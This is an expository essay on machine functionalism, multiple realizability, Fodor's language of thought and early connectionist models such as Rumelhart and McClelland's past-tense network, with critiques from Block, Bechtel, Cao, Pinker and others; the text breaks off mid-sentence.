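where ∃P means "there is a property P such that". The definition mentions inputs, outputs and the relations between P and Q, but it leaves open what P and Q are. In one machine P could be the position of a gear, and in another it could be a voltage. Block calls these properties realizations of S1. Functionalists think that pain is like S1 in this respect: its causal role makes it pain, whatever it consists of.

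### Putnam's hypothesis about pain

Putnam first used such machines only as an analogy. In a 1960 paper he compared the logical states of Turing machines with human mental states and, as *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014) recounts, explained how a machine could have a counterpart to the privacy of the mental. He argued that something very like the mind-body problem would arise for a machine, since one can ask how a state in its table relates to the state of its circuits. If so, the problem is not specific to living things.

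Putnam turned the analogy into a theory in *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967 under another title. His theory uses probabilistic automata. The present state and input determine exactly what Block's machine does next, but they determine only the probability of each next state and output in a probabilistic automaton. For example, a 1 received in S1 might lead to S2 with probability 0.95 and leave the machine in S1 with probability 0.05. A deterministic machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Putnam also replaced the Turing machine's tape with inputs from sense organs and outputs to motor organs.

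He then defined a "Description" of a system as a true statement that the system has distinct states, and that these are related to one another and to its inputs and outputs by the probabilities in a particular table. The table is the system's functional organisation relative to that Description. Anyone who knows which state the system is in knows a good deal about how it is likely to behave, but nothing about its chemistry. Putnam's hypothesis has four clauses:

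1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with the Description is in pain exactly when it receives some input from the set.

Putnam admitted that the first clause is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. He later developed this thought into an argument against his own theory. The second clause contains most of the theory's content. Putnam could not specify the right kind of Description, but he suggested that the organism must have something like a ranking of preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage to its body. The third clause prevents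 a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. The inputs in the fourth clause are the signals from the damage sensors, which must rank very low in the organism's preferences.

Read strictly, the fourth clause defines being in pain as receiving certain inputs while having the right organisation, rather than as being in any one state in the table. Most later discussion concerns a simpler and more general claim, that each type of mental state is one of the machine states in an organism's best Description. This is what philosophers usually mean by machine functionalism, and what its critics attacked.

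### Behaviour and brain states

Putnam was arguing against two other accounts of mental states. One was logical behaviourism, which held that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about how people are disposed to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Henry has a toothache" would mean roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. This view about meaning differs from the behaviourism of Watson and Skinner, which was a programme for psychology.

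Such translations fail because behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Gene may believe that it will rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. A machine state can accommodate this, since believing that it will rain could be a state that leads to taking an umbrella if one also wants to stay dry. Ned Block retells a more extreme counterexample of Putnam's in *What Is Functionalism?* (2007), in which a community of perfect actors feel pain but, as a matter of natural law, have all the behavioural dispositions of people who feel none. If such actors are possible, pain isn't a disposition to behave in any particular way.

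Identity theorists, including the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, held in the 1950s that sensations are brain processes. The usual example is that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, just as water is H₂O. Some philosophers objected that people can know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. Putnam thought this a bad objection because people can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. He therefore needed an empirical reason to reject the identity theory.

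He argued against the claim that pain is a single type of brain state. Functionalists can accept that each particular pain is a physical event, and most do. They deny only that all pains have something physical in common that makes them pains.

### Mammals, octopuses and Martians

According to Putnam, identity theorists must find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and could not occur in a creature unable to feel pain. It must be a possible state of the brains of mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain. Identity theorists need a matching physical state for every other mental state too, so their theory is false if even one, such as hunger, occurs in both mammals and octopuses but corresponds to a different physical state in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a mental state exists.

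Putnam did not claim to have proved his case, because he knew that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals. He also considered the reply that hunger is the physical state "mammal-hunger or octopus-hunger", and dismissed it as ad hoc. Defining hunger this way would give up the original aim of finding what all hungry creatures physically share.

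Functional organisation looked like a better candidate. We would not call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour was aimed at drinking and it stopped once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some evidence of similar organisation, but much weaker evidence of similar chemistry.

In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) gave three further arguments for multiple realizability. Different brain structures can serve the same function, as when early injury causes right-handed people to develop language in the right hemisphere. Species that face similar pressures may evolve similar psychologies with different physiologies. And if mental terms can apply to machines at all, someone could probably build a machine that matched an organism psychologically but not physically.

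### Is the octopus in the same state?

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that Putnam's argument describes mental states in less detail than brain states. We can call a human state and an octopus state "pain" only by ignoring many differences, such as that a person with a bad tooth may worry about the bill or telephone a dentist. If we describe brains just as loosely, humans and octopuses may well share a brain state too. If we describe the two brains in enough detail to tell them apart, we should describe the pains in as much detail, and then the pains also differ. Neither comparison gives us one mental state with two physical realizations.

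*Multiple realizability revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1999) supports this with evidence from how neuroscientists map the brain. Neuroscientists use psychological measures to tell brain areas apart, and they compare species in the process. This would be a strange method if the same mental function regularly depended on unrelated structures in different animals.

One good reply is that comparable brain areas in related species are mostly homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor, so we should expect them to resemble each other. *Testing Multiple Readability*, a discussion of Bechtel and Mundale's paper, makes this point and argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a possible example, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees rely on quite different structures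 called mushroom bodies. A sceptic can still ask whether a bee's memory and a person's are the same kind of state.

The second reply is that a loose enough description of a brain may itself be a functional description. Suppose that human and octopus brains share only "tissue that receives signals of damage and changes behaviour to avoid more of it". That describes the kind of role functionalists had said all pains have in common. So the objection about detail counts against Putnam only if the shared brain state is more definite than a role. Nobody has yet described such a state for the octopus and the mammal.

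Kenneth Aizawa's *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) also rejects Bechtel and Mundale's conclusion. Aizawa and Carl Gillett have argued that differences in the parts of a system can compensate for one another. For example, a wire's electrical resistance depends on its length and cross-sectional area, but doubling both leaves the resistance unchanged.

Block and Fodor's argument from the adaptable brain has fared less well. Researchers redirected young ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. But they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and the rewired tissue developed some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex. So it's doubtful that they had the same capacity as ordinary ferrets, or that the structure behind it was very different. In *Does neuroplasticity support the hypothesis of multiple realizability?*,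 Maimon and Hemmo (2022) go further and argue that the brain's adaptability comes from mechanisms it already has, and so gives no support to multiple realizability.

### How much does function demand of its material?

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao disputes the assumption that many different materials could do a brain's work, arguing that the more complicated a function is, the fewer things can perform it. Philosophers' usual examples of things that could be made from different materials have one simple job, but neurons do much more than fire or stay silent. They respond to chemicals such as nitric oxide that diffuse through the surrounding tissue, neighbouring cells called astrocytes regulate their synapses, and their metabolism is closely linked to their signalling. A chip that performed all of a neuron's functions would have to do all this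 too, and at the right speed. Cao points out that although the brain's colour has no function, probably no set of green materials could duplicate everything the brain does.

Cao remains a functionalist. On this view, organisation makes something a mind, but very few kinds of thing could have the required organisation. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about whether other systems could realise narrow capacities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's functions matter.

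A functionalist who wants to keep multiple realizability can ask which of these functions belong to the mental state. If being hungry requires only the right relations to food, learning, desires and action, then the diffusion of nitric oxide may be just the way our bodies happen to achieve them. If hunger requires the brain's detailed dynamics, hardly anything without a brain could be hungry. We can't decide between these views from evidence about neurons alone, because we also need to know how much detail the best psychological explanations include. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compares neural activity to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. If psychology deals with patterns like that, they could be multiply realized even within a single brain. Cao doesn't dispute that such patterns would be useful for explanation, but doubts that they are likely to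 exist.

Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), defended the idea that a science can have laws about things with nothing physical in common. He used the example of money, since an economic law can cover strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, point out that the law he chose, Gresham's law, is an awkward example. It states that bad money drives out good, and it originally depended on what the money was made of, because people spent worn or clipped coins and kept the ones with their full weight of metal. They are right about this example, but it doesn't follow that every law about money depends on what the money is made of.

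Polger and Shapiro's main argument is that many philosophers confuse two senses of "abstract" when they infer that mental states must be multiply realizable because computational states are. A Turing machine is an abstract object like a number, and no physical thing has its endless tape, whereas a computational description of a brain is abstract only in that it omits details. Omitting details from a description doesn't make the thing described multiply realizable. Water, for example, is still H₂O when we call it "the stuff that fills the oceans".

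This conflicts with Colombo's view that the computational theory of mind entails that mental states could have different physical realizations, and that Cao's doubts therefore count against the theory. Some computations do have different realizations, since a clerk with a pencil and an electronic circuit can both follow the unary adder's seven rules. But the adder requires little of its material, and a computation that depends on strict speed and connectivity might require much more. Polger and Shapiro therefore seem right that we can't infer from "the mind computes" alone how many kinds of thing could have a mind. If so, computationalism could survive even if Putnam was wrong about the octopus.

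### One state at a time

Block and Fodor accepted multiple realizability but rejected machine functionalism. They first pointed out that an automaton is in only one machine state at a time, while a person can be hungry, have a headache and be thinking about Tuesday at the same time. Each machine state could instead stand for a combination of mental states. Ten mental states that can each be present or absent independently would then need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, machine states. But hunger would then be a feature that 512 machine states share, rather than a machine state itself. Block and Fodor suggested that a set of automata running in parallel would be a better model.

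Their next objection is that machine states are too easy to tell apart. Suppose your most likely response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and mine is "darn". Our outputs differ, so we are in different machine states, and machine functionalism implies that we have different types of pain. A difference in one state can also make other states differ. Imagine a copy of Block's machine that outputs "Not odd" instead of "Even". Its second state differs from S2 because the output differs, and its first state differs from S1 because it leads to a different second state. The two machines have no states in common, although both keep count in the same way. In general, if every state in each of two deterministic automata can eventually lead to every other state in that automaton, the two automata share either all their states or none. Real people always differ somewhere, so on this view no two people would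 ever be in the same mental state.

Block and Fodor also worried that a state could play the whole role of pain without feeling like anything. Block later illustrated this with an imagined nation whose people are organised to work like one brain. Such a state would be a problem for every kind of functionalism. The two objections that most influenced later computational theories are about thoughts.

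### Too many thoughts for the table

Thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle to the number of different thoughts a person can have. Someone can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on. A probabilistic automaton has a finite number of machine states, which is too few for every possible belief to be a separate state.

Block and Fodor agreed that nobody ever has more than finitely many thoughts, but they attributed the limit to memory and mortality, not to the way people represent arithmetic. With more tape, the unary adder can do longer sums without any change to its table. Similarly, a person who runs out of room in a mental calculation can continue on paper without learning any new arithmetic. Machine functionalists put the limit in the table, so more memory wouldn't remove it.

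A defender could refuse to idealise in this way and postulate an enormous finite table instead. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs like "loves", a person can form 100 million thoughts of the simple form "John loves Mary", before combining any of them with "and" or "because". The table would need a separate state for each thought, although 1,100 words and a rule for putting them together are enough to express all 100 million.

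Thought is also systematic, meaning that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. This example comes from Fodor's later work, while the 1972 paper used the relation between believing P and believing both P and Q. Suppose that thinking that John loves Mary is machine state S17 and thinking that Mary loves John is S204. The numbers are only labels, and the two states share no part that stands for John. An automaton could just as well have S17 without a state for the converse thought, so machine functionalists can't explain why we don't meet people who can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John.

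They can always add the missing state, but this makes the theory consistent with systematicity without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another response, which is to deny that a theory of what mental states are has to explain systematicity, and it judges that the two objections are perhaps not decisive. The objections are still good reasons to look for another theory, particularly because one change would deal with both. A finite grammar of the kind Chomsky proposed explains both why there is no limit to the number of sentences and why sentences resemble one another systematically. Block and Fodor thought much the same must be true of thoughts.

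### What a better theory would need

Block and Fodor left open the possibility that the mind is an automaton. They distinguished machine states, which are the entries in the table, from computational states, which are any states definable in terms of inputs, outputs and machine states. "Has just proved Fermat's last theorem", for example, describes a computational state. The number of computational states is unlimited, so every possible thought could correspond to one. But we learn very little from this until somebody specifies which computational state goes with which thought.

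Many functionalists gave up machine tables and defined mental states by their roles in a psychological theory, using the method Block used to define S1. This lets a system be in several mental states at once. It doesn't solve the problem about thoughts, because a theory that lists every belief separately is as unmanageable as a table that does.

A better theory would need a finite stock of elements and rules for combining them into an unlimited number of thoughts. The same elements would have to recur in different thoughts, so that the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same parts in a different arrangement. Mental processes would also have to be sensitive to the arrangement, since the two thoughts have different consequences. In a Turing machine, the symbols on the tape can have this kind of structure but the states of the head cannot, and Fodor turned to the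 symbols.

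## How can manipulating symbols amount to reasoning?

Fodor proposed that people think in a mental language, called the language of thought or Mentalese. Its sentences are physical patterns in the brain, much as the sentences in a computer's memory are patterns of electric charge. William of Ockham had worked out the idea of a mental language in some detail in the fourteenth century. Fodor added the claim that thinking is computation over mental sentences.

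### A belief as a relation to a sentence

According to Fodor, a woman believes that the tap works if she stands in a certain relation to a mental sentence with that meaning, and the relation depends on how her mind uses the sentence. Sentences she believes serve as premises in her reasoning and guide her in getting what she wants. If she only hopes that the tap works, her mind uses the same sentence differently. Philosophers often speak of a "belief box" and a "desire box", but the boxes stand for kinds of use and needn't be places in the brain. Fodor could therefore keep a functional account of the difference between believing and hoping without a separate machine state for everything a person can believe.

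Mentalese isn't English or any other spoken language. Rey (1998) points out in *Language of thought* that it could exist in people who say they don't think in words, and even in chimpanzees. By convention, philosophers write its words in capitals.

The simplest expressions are atomic concepts, and they combine into larger units called constituents. In the thought that the candidate from Trenton has a toupee, an example from Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, "the candidate from Trenton" is a constituent but "Trenton has" is not, although the two words are neighbours. Mentalese is also compositional, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its constituents and how they are arranged. A tiny language with the words JOHN, MARY, LOVES and AND needs only two rules:

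1. A name, then LOVES, then a name is a sentence. It is true if the first person loves the second.
2. If S and T are sentences, (S AND T) is a sentence. It is true if S and T are both true.

The first rule gives four sentences. The second rule applies to its own results, so any two sentences can become parts of a longer one, and there is no longest sentence. This explains productivity. The rules also explain systematicity, because anyone who can form JOHN LOVES MARY already has all the words and rules needed for MARY LOVES JOHN.

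Porot and Mandelbaum, who defend the theory, concede that there is no direct evidence that thought is productive, because every thinker runs out of memory and time. Systematicity is the better argument, since it concerns thoughts of ordinary length. But the evidence for it comes mainly from what people can say and from introspection, so it is weaker for babies and animals.

Thinking of John and then of tallness is different from believing that John is tall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains. Only the belief is true or false. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that association binds simple ideas into complex ones, but ideas that merely occur together don't make up a belief. A mental sentence can be true or false because its grammar applies TALL to JOHN.

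### From shape to truth

Good reasoning depends on what thoughts mean, but physical mechanisms respond to properties such as shape, position and electric charge. This makes it puzzling how any physical thing could reason. Fodor's solution combines two discoveries. Logicians had found rules that depend only on the form of sentences but never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Turing had shown that a machine can follow such rules. A machine can therefore draw good inferences without any part of it understanding the premises.

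Suppose you believe that there is no coffee at home, and that if there is none, you should stop at the shop. Let P and Q abbreviate the Mentalese sentences for "there is no coffee at home" and "I should stop at the shop". Your store of beliefs then contains two strings, P and IF P THEN Q. A machine can derive Q from them in four steps.

| Step | What the machine does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds a string that begins with IF | IF P THEN Q |
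| 2 | copies whatever is between IF and THEN | P |
| 3 | finds a stored string that matches the copy, symbol for symbol | P |
| 4 | writes whatever follows THEN as a new string | Q |

Each step depends only on the shapes and order of the symbols. If P itself contained an IF and a THEN, the machine would have to count brackets to find the right THEN, but it can recognize brackets by their shape too. The machine would take the same steps if P and Q were about the moon, or if they had no meaning at all.

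Checking every combination of truth and falsehood for P and Q shows why the result can be trusted. Logicians usually define "if P then Q" as false when P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise.

| P | Q | IF P THEN Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Both premises are true only in the first row, and Q is true there too. Many philosophers think the everyday "if" has a more complicated meaning than this table gives it. The inference is still valid as long as "if P then Q" is never true when P is true and Q is false.

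A machine could just as easily follow a bad rule, such as one that writes P when it finds Q and IF P THEN Q. In the third row, that rule leads from two true premises to a false conclusion, as it might if you should stop at the shop because you are out of milk. So manipulating symbols by their shape amounts to reasoning only if the rules suit what the symbols mean. Programmers give computers such rules, and on Fodor's view evolution and learning must have given them to us.

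Around 1930 Gödel proved that a small set of rules of this kind is enough to derive everything that follows from given premises in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some".

A machine can apply a rule without storing a sentence that states it. The unary adder doesn't read a description of its table before each move, and a mind could likewise be built to write Q when it has stored P and IF P THEN Q. Fodor can therefore avoid a regress that Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. If the machine had to understand its rule first, and so needed a further sentence stating that Q follows from P and IF P THEN Q, it would need another sentence to justify using that one, and so on without end.

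I find this argument convincing as an account of how a physical thing could reason deductively.

This account doesn't show that people actually reason by manipulating symbols. It also covers only deduction. Much everyday reasoning consists of finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, and Fodor himself doubted that computation could explain how people do this. The account also leaves open whether a thought's meaning affects what the thought causes.

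### Symbols, operations and rules

A complete model of reasoning must specify the symbols, the elementary operations on them and the rules that determine which operation comes next. In the coffee example, the operations are finding, copying, matching and writing. A fuller model would also need rules for stopping, since a machine that kept joining its beliefs with AND would fill its memory with useless truths. Fodor argued that there must be a language of thought without saying much about its vocabulary, and Porot and Mandelbaum acknowledge that most early accounts also lacked this detail.

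Some psychologists now try to fill this gap by experiment. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) describe a study in which Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented words from examples. "Wudsy", for instance, might apply to the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers then compared people's answers with those of several computer models, each with a different set of built-in logical symbols.

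Models that can express the same concepts can still make different predictions. The single symbol NAND, meaning "not both", is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". But "A or B" becomes (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B), and a learner who prefers short definitions should find it harder than a learner with a built-in OR. Models with no logical symbols matched people poorly. Models with one logical symbol did better, and models with "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better still. Adding "all" and "some" improved the match again.

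In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), the psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts that this experiment reveals the basic symbols of thought. He points out that the participants were adults and that the objects had easily named features. Children under about five have great difficulty learning categories from even simple logical rules. The experiment is good evidence about how adults learn such definitions, but it can't show whether they were born with the symbols or acquired them, perhaps from language.

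### Are basic concepts innate?

To learn "wudsy", a person has to guess a definition and test it against examples. The guess is a mental sentence, so the person must already have the concepts TALLEST, BLUE, GREEN and OR. Fodor thought all concept learning works like this, and concluded that nobody can learn an atomic concept. If GREEN is atomic, the correct guess about the word "green" is that it applies to things that are GREEN, and only someone who already has the concept can make that guess. Fodor also argued that very few everyday words have definitions. Most of our concepts would then be atomic and therefore innate, including CARBURETTOR.

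Many people take this conclusion as a sign that the argument is flawed. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the assumption that all learning consists of testing hypotheses built from concepts one already has. On her account, children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, then work out what the first few words mean, and finally notice that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before. Followers of Fodor can reply that children who notice this must already be able to think ONE MORE.

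Piantadosi argued in 2021 that even AND and OR can be learned. One logical concept can be defined using others, since "P or Q" is equivalent to "if not P, then Q". But as the psychologist Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti points out in a commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' article, such a definition requires a system at least as powerful as the one it defines. This suggests that learners need a powerful system to start with, a much weaker claim than that they start with the concept CARBURETTOR.

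Fodor later distinguished "innate" from "unlearned". A concept could arise during a person's life through a brain process that doesn't involve testing hypotheses. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't explain why people usually acquire the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from something else. The assumption about learning still seems the weakest part of Fodor's argument, and the language of thought doesn't depend on it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept the language of thought but not the claim that every concept with its own word is unlearned.

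### Maps and pictures

Mental symbols need not resemble sentences. A map is compositional too, because what it represents depends on its markers and their positions. Someone who can draw the church north of the school can use the same markers to draw the school north of the church. Productivity and systematicity are therefore good evidence that thoughts have parts, but weaker evidence that the parts form sentences.

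One can delete "red" from "a red dog" and leave the rest intact, but in a picture of a red dog the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape. Fodor argued that pictures can't be what we believe, because a picture by itself is neither true nor false. A picture of a man climbing a hill could equally show him sliding down it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his claim is now widely disputed. A picture might well be true or false once there is a fixed way to interpret it, just as a sentence is true or false only once its words have meanings.

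Logic is harder to do with pictures. A picture of a park without a rabbit can represent the rabbit's absence, but it has no separate part that means NOT and can be combined with any other thought. Different formats can still work together. Applying a rule for inferring B from A OR B and NOT A only requires checking that the two occurrences of A match, so A and B could be maps. Fodor accepted that the mind uses several formats, and most current defenders of the language of thought agree, so they need evidence about which mental processes use sentences.

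### Evidence from perception, infants and animals

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that they think mark a language of thought:

- **Discrete constituents:** one part can be removed without removing the others.
- **Role-filler independence:** JOHN is the same symbol whether John is the lover or the beloved.
- **Predicate-argument structure:** a predicate such as TALL applies to a subject such as JOHN to give something true or false.
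- **Logical operators:** there are separate symbols for "not", "or" and the like.
- **Inferential promiscuity:** the representations are available for many inferences, which can happen automatically.
- **Abstract content:** a symbol can stand for bottles in general, without any particular shape or colour.

They claim that the six properties tend to occur together, so that finding one makes the others more likely, but they don't claim that every language of thought has all six. They look for the properties where thought seems least like language.

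One of their cases is the object file, a temporary mental record that lets a person track a visible object as it moves. People can keep tracking an object after forgetting its colour or shape. They can forget whether a book was open but remember its colour, and they sometimes attach a feature of one object to another. If object files were like photographs, one would expect an object's features to fade together. The files also seem to record abstract categories. After seeing a picture of an apple on a moving object, people respond faster to the word "apple" on that object, but "bread" doesn't produce the same benefit for "butter".

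Ned Block objects that these experiments concern working memory, where the mind may have recoded what it saw. He thinks perception itself is picture-like. For example, when two shapes flash alternately, people see one shape moving smoothly and gradually changing into the other. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that object files are also involved in this kind of apparent motion, and that even if Block is right, visual memory would contain sentence-like representations. The second reply seems fair, but in making it they give up the more surprising claim that we perceive in sentences.

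The evidence about logic in infants is less clear. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a snake and a ball, then hid both behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, but the infants couldn't see which. When the snake came out, the infants could in principle reason that the cup held the snake or the ball, that it didn't hold the snake, and that it therefore held the ball. They looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the snake. While the snake was in view, their pupils widened and their eyes moved towards the cup, as adults' did.

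Carey explains this without assuming that the infants have symbols for "or" and "not". The infants have two object files, one for the snake and one for the ball. When they see the snake, they match it to its file, which leaves the other file for the object still hidden. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that adults, who can reason with "or", show the same eye movements. But adults might also solve such an easy task by matching, so the similarity is compatible with both explanations.

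A harder test uses four cups in two pairs. The experimenter hides one reward in each pair and then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. Someone who avoids the empty cup and picks at random will choose the certain cup a third of the time. According to Carey, two-and-a-half-year-olds choose it half the time, and so do most three-year-olds. She suggests that they imagine the reward in one cup of the uncertain pair and then treat that guess as fact, so that cup and the certain one seem equally good to them. Chimpanzees also choose the certain cup half the time.

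Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version of the task. Griffin is only one bird, but Carey's mechanism can't easily explain the result. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suspect that the task overloads young children's memory, and cite an easier one with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. But that task requires less logic as well as less memory, because the children could see what each machine contained.

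As of September 2025, Porot and Mandelbaum still treated when infants can first use "not" in thought as an open question. They reported that some researchers think infants can do so by twelve months, while others put it at seventeen to nineteen months, about when children begin to understand the word.

The evidence that adults respond to logical form is stronger. Consider the argument "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly". When asked only whether the conclusion is believable, people take longer to reject "penguins fly" after this argument than after one from which it doesn't follow. The effect persists when they have to remember something else at the same time. People evidently register whether an argument is valid even when they have no reason to. This fits the idea of automatic rules that operate on form, but we can't tell from it which rules they are. Adults may also have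 acquired the rules through decades of using language.

### Is sentence-like structure enough?

More broadly, Lupyan objects that human thought is messier than we would expect if it used a language of thought. In one experiment, about 40 per cent of participants failed to discover a category based on who was acting on whom. Those who succeeded applied it more readily to typical agents than to unusual ones, which is surprising if AGENT is a role that anything can fill equally well. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute many reasoning errors to how the mind stores and uses beliefs rather than to their format. That may be right, but a theory that explains successes by format and failures by storage and use needs independent evidence about how the mind stores and uses beliefs.

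The philosophers Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery question the inference from the six properties to a language of thought. Other formats can have some of these properties, and no case in the article has more than four. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that critics should name a specific alternative for each case and test it. This is reasonable research advice, and Carey's matching explanation follows it. Until such tests are done, though, the clustering of the properties is more a promising hypothesis than an established fact.

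David Chalmers accepts that thoughts have a sentence-like structure, in which a concept such as BIDEN can be combined with PRESIDENT and recombined with other concepts. But he denies that this supports Fodor's stronger claim that mental computation operates on those symbols as its basic units. Inferring Q from P and IF P THEN Q might instead result from many operations on smaller elements, none of which stands for anything by itself. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that combining symbols is a computation even if smaller operations produce it. They are right, but Fodor explained reasoning by claiming that the symbols' own shapes drive the process. If operations on smaller elements drive it instead, we need a different explanation of why it conforms to logic.

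## Are neural networks an alternative to symbols in the mind?

Many connectionists think the mind computes without symbols of Fodor's kind. In their networks, knowledge lies in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* compares the units to neurons and the weights to the effects of synapses. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that similar networks can do logic, but the wiring of those networks never changed. The networks of the 1980s could learn, and often no single unit stood for a word, a rule or a belief.

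### How a network computes and learns

Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and passes it along its connections to other units. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection and adds up the results:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. An activation function then turns the sum into the unit's own activation. The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, used output units that are either on or off, and that come on with probability

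p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where θ is the unit's threshold and T determines how random its behaviour is. Suppose that three of a unit's inputs are on, each with a weight of 15, and that θ is 0 and T is 15. The sum is 45, so p = 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 per cent. If the three weights were −15, the unit would come on about 5 per cent of the time.

The network is trained on inputs paired with their correct outputs. If a unit stays off when it should have come on, the learning procedure adds 1 to the weight of every connection from an active input. If the unit comes on when it should have stayed off, the procedure subtracts 1 from those weights. The procedure also adjusts the threshold, but this example keeps it at 0. The table shows a unit that should come on for one particular pattern with three active inputs.

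| Corrections so far | Weight of each active connection | Sum | Chance of coming on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 88% |
| 15 | 15 | 45 | 95% |

Learning slows down as the unit improves, because it makes fewer mistakes to correct.

When a network stores many associations in the same weights, learning new ones can temporarily disrupt old ones. Rumelhart and McClelland showed this with a network of eight input units and eight output units. Every input consisted of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output kept the first two units and swapped 7 for 8 or 8 for 7. The only exception was 1-4-7, which had to stay 1-4-7. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, until each output unit was right about 90 per cent of the time. Then they trained it on all eighteen patterns.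 After ten rounds the network was wrongly swapping the 7 in the exception too, because seventeen patterns were pushing the shared weights towards swapping and only one was pushing against it. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

That network has only one layer of adjustable connections, and no such network can compute certain simple functions, such as "one or the other but not both". Later networks have more layers of units between input and output. They usually learn by many small adjustments that reduce the overall error, but their basic operations are still weighted sums and activation functions.

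### A network learns the past tense

Young children often say "went" correctly, later start saying "goed", and eventually return to "went". During the middle period they also add the regular ending to invented verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked". Psychologists had taken this as strong evidence that children acquire a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that a network could go through the same stages without a rule, for the same reason that a network got the pattern 1-4-7 wrong and then right again.

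Their network had 460 input units for the verb's basic form and 460 output units for its past tense, and every input unit was connected to every output unit. Each unit represented a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds. For example, one unit turned on for any word with a vowel between two consonants that briefly block the airflow through the mouth, as k and m do in "came". The network first trained on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through each one ten times. Training then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 verbs 190 times.

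When the new verbs arrived, performance on the common irregular verbs fell. For about twenty rounds, forms like "gived" were stronger than forms like "gave", and then the correct forms recovered. By the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. It also matched some finer details of children's speech that Rumelhart and McClelland had not built in. Mistakes like "camed", for example, became more common relative to mistakes like "comed" as training went on.

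Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. One of its answers for "cling" was the correct "clung", but it also gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" as the past tense of "tour". They concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, or even that there are any. They compared the rules of language to the shape of a honeycomb, which a rule can describe even though the wax contains no such rule.

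### Pinker and Prince's critique

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, examined the model in great detail and rejected nearly all of these conclusions. They counted 24 failures among the 72 regular verbs in the final test, while Rumelhart and McClelland had counted 60 successes out of 66 from the same results. Rumelhart and McClelland left out six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", for which the network gave no strong answer, and they counted a verb as correct if the right form was among the strong answers. Pinker and Prince required it to be the only one. Their standard is better for an adult speaker, who doesn't hesitate between "mapped" and "mapted". The network looks less bad as a model of children, since children in kindergarten and first grade gave regular past tenses for only 51 per cent of the invented verbs in a well-known experiment, though they presumably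 did not say things like "membled", as the network did.

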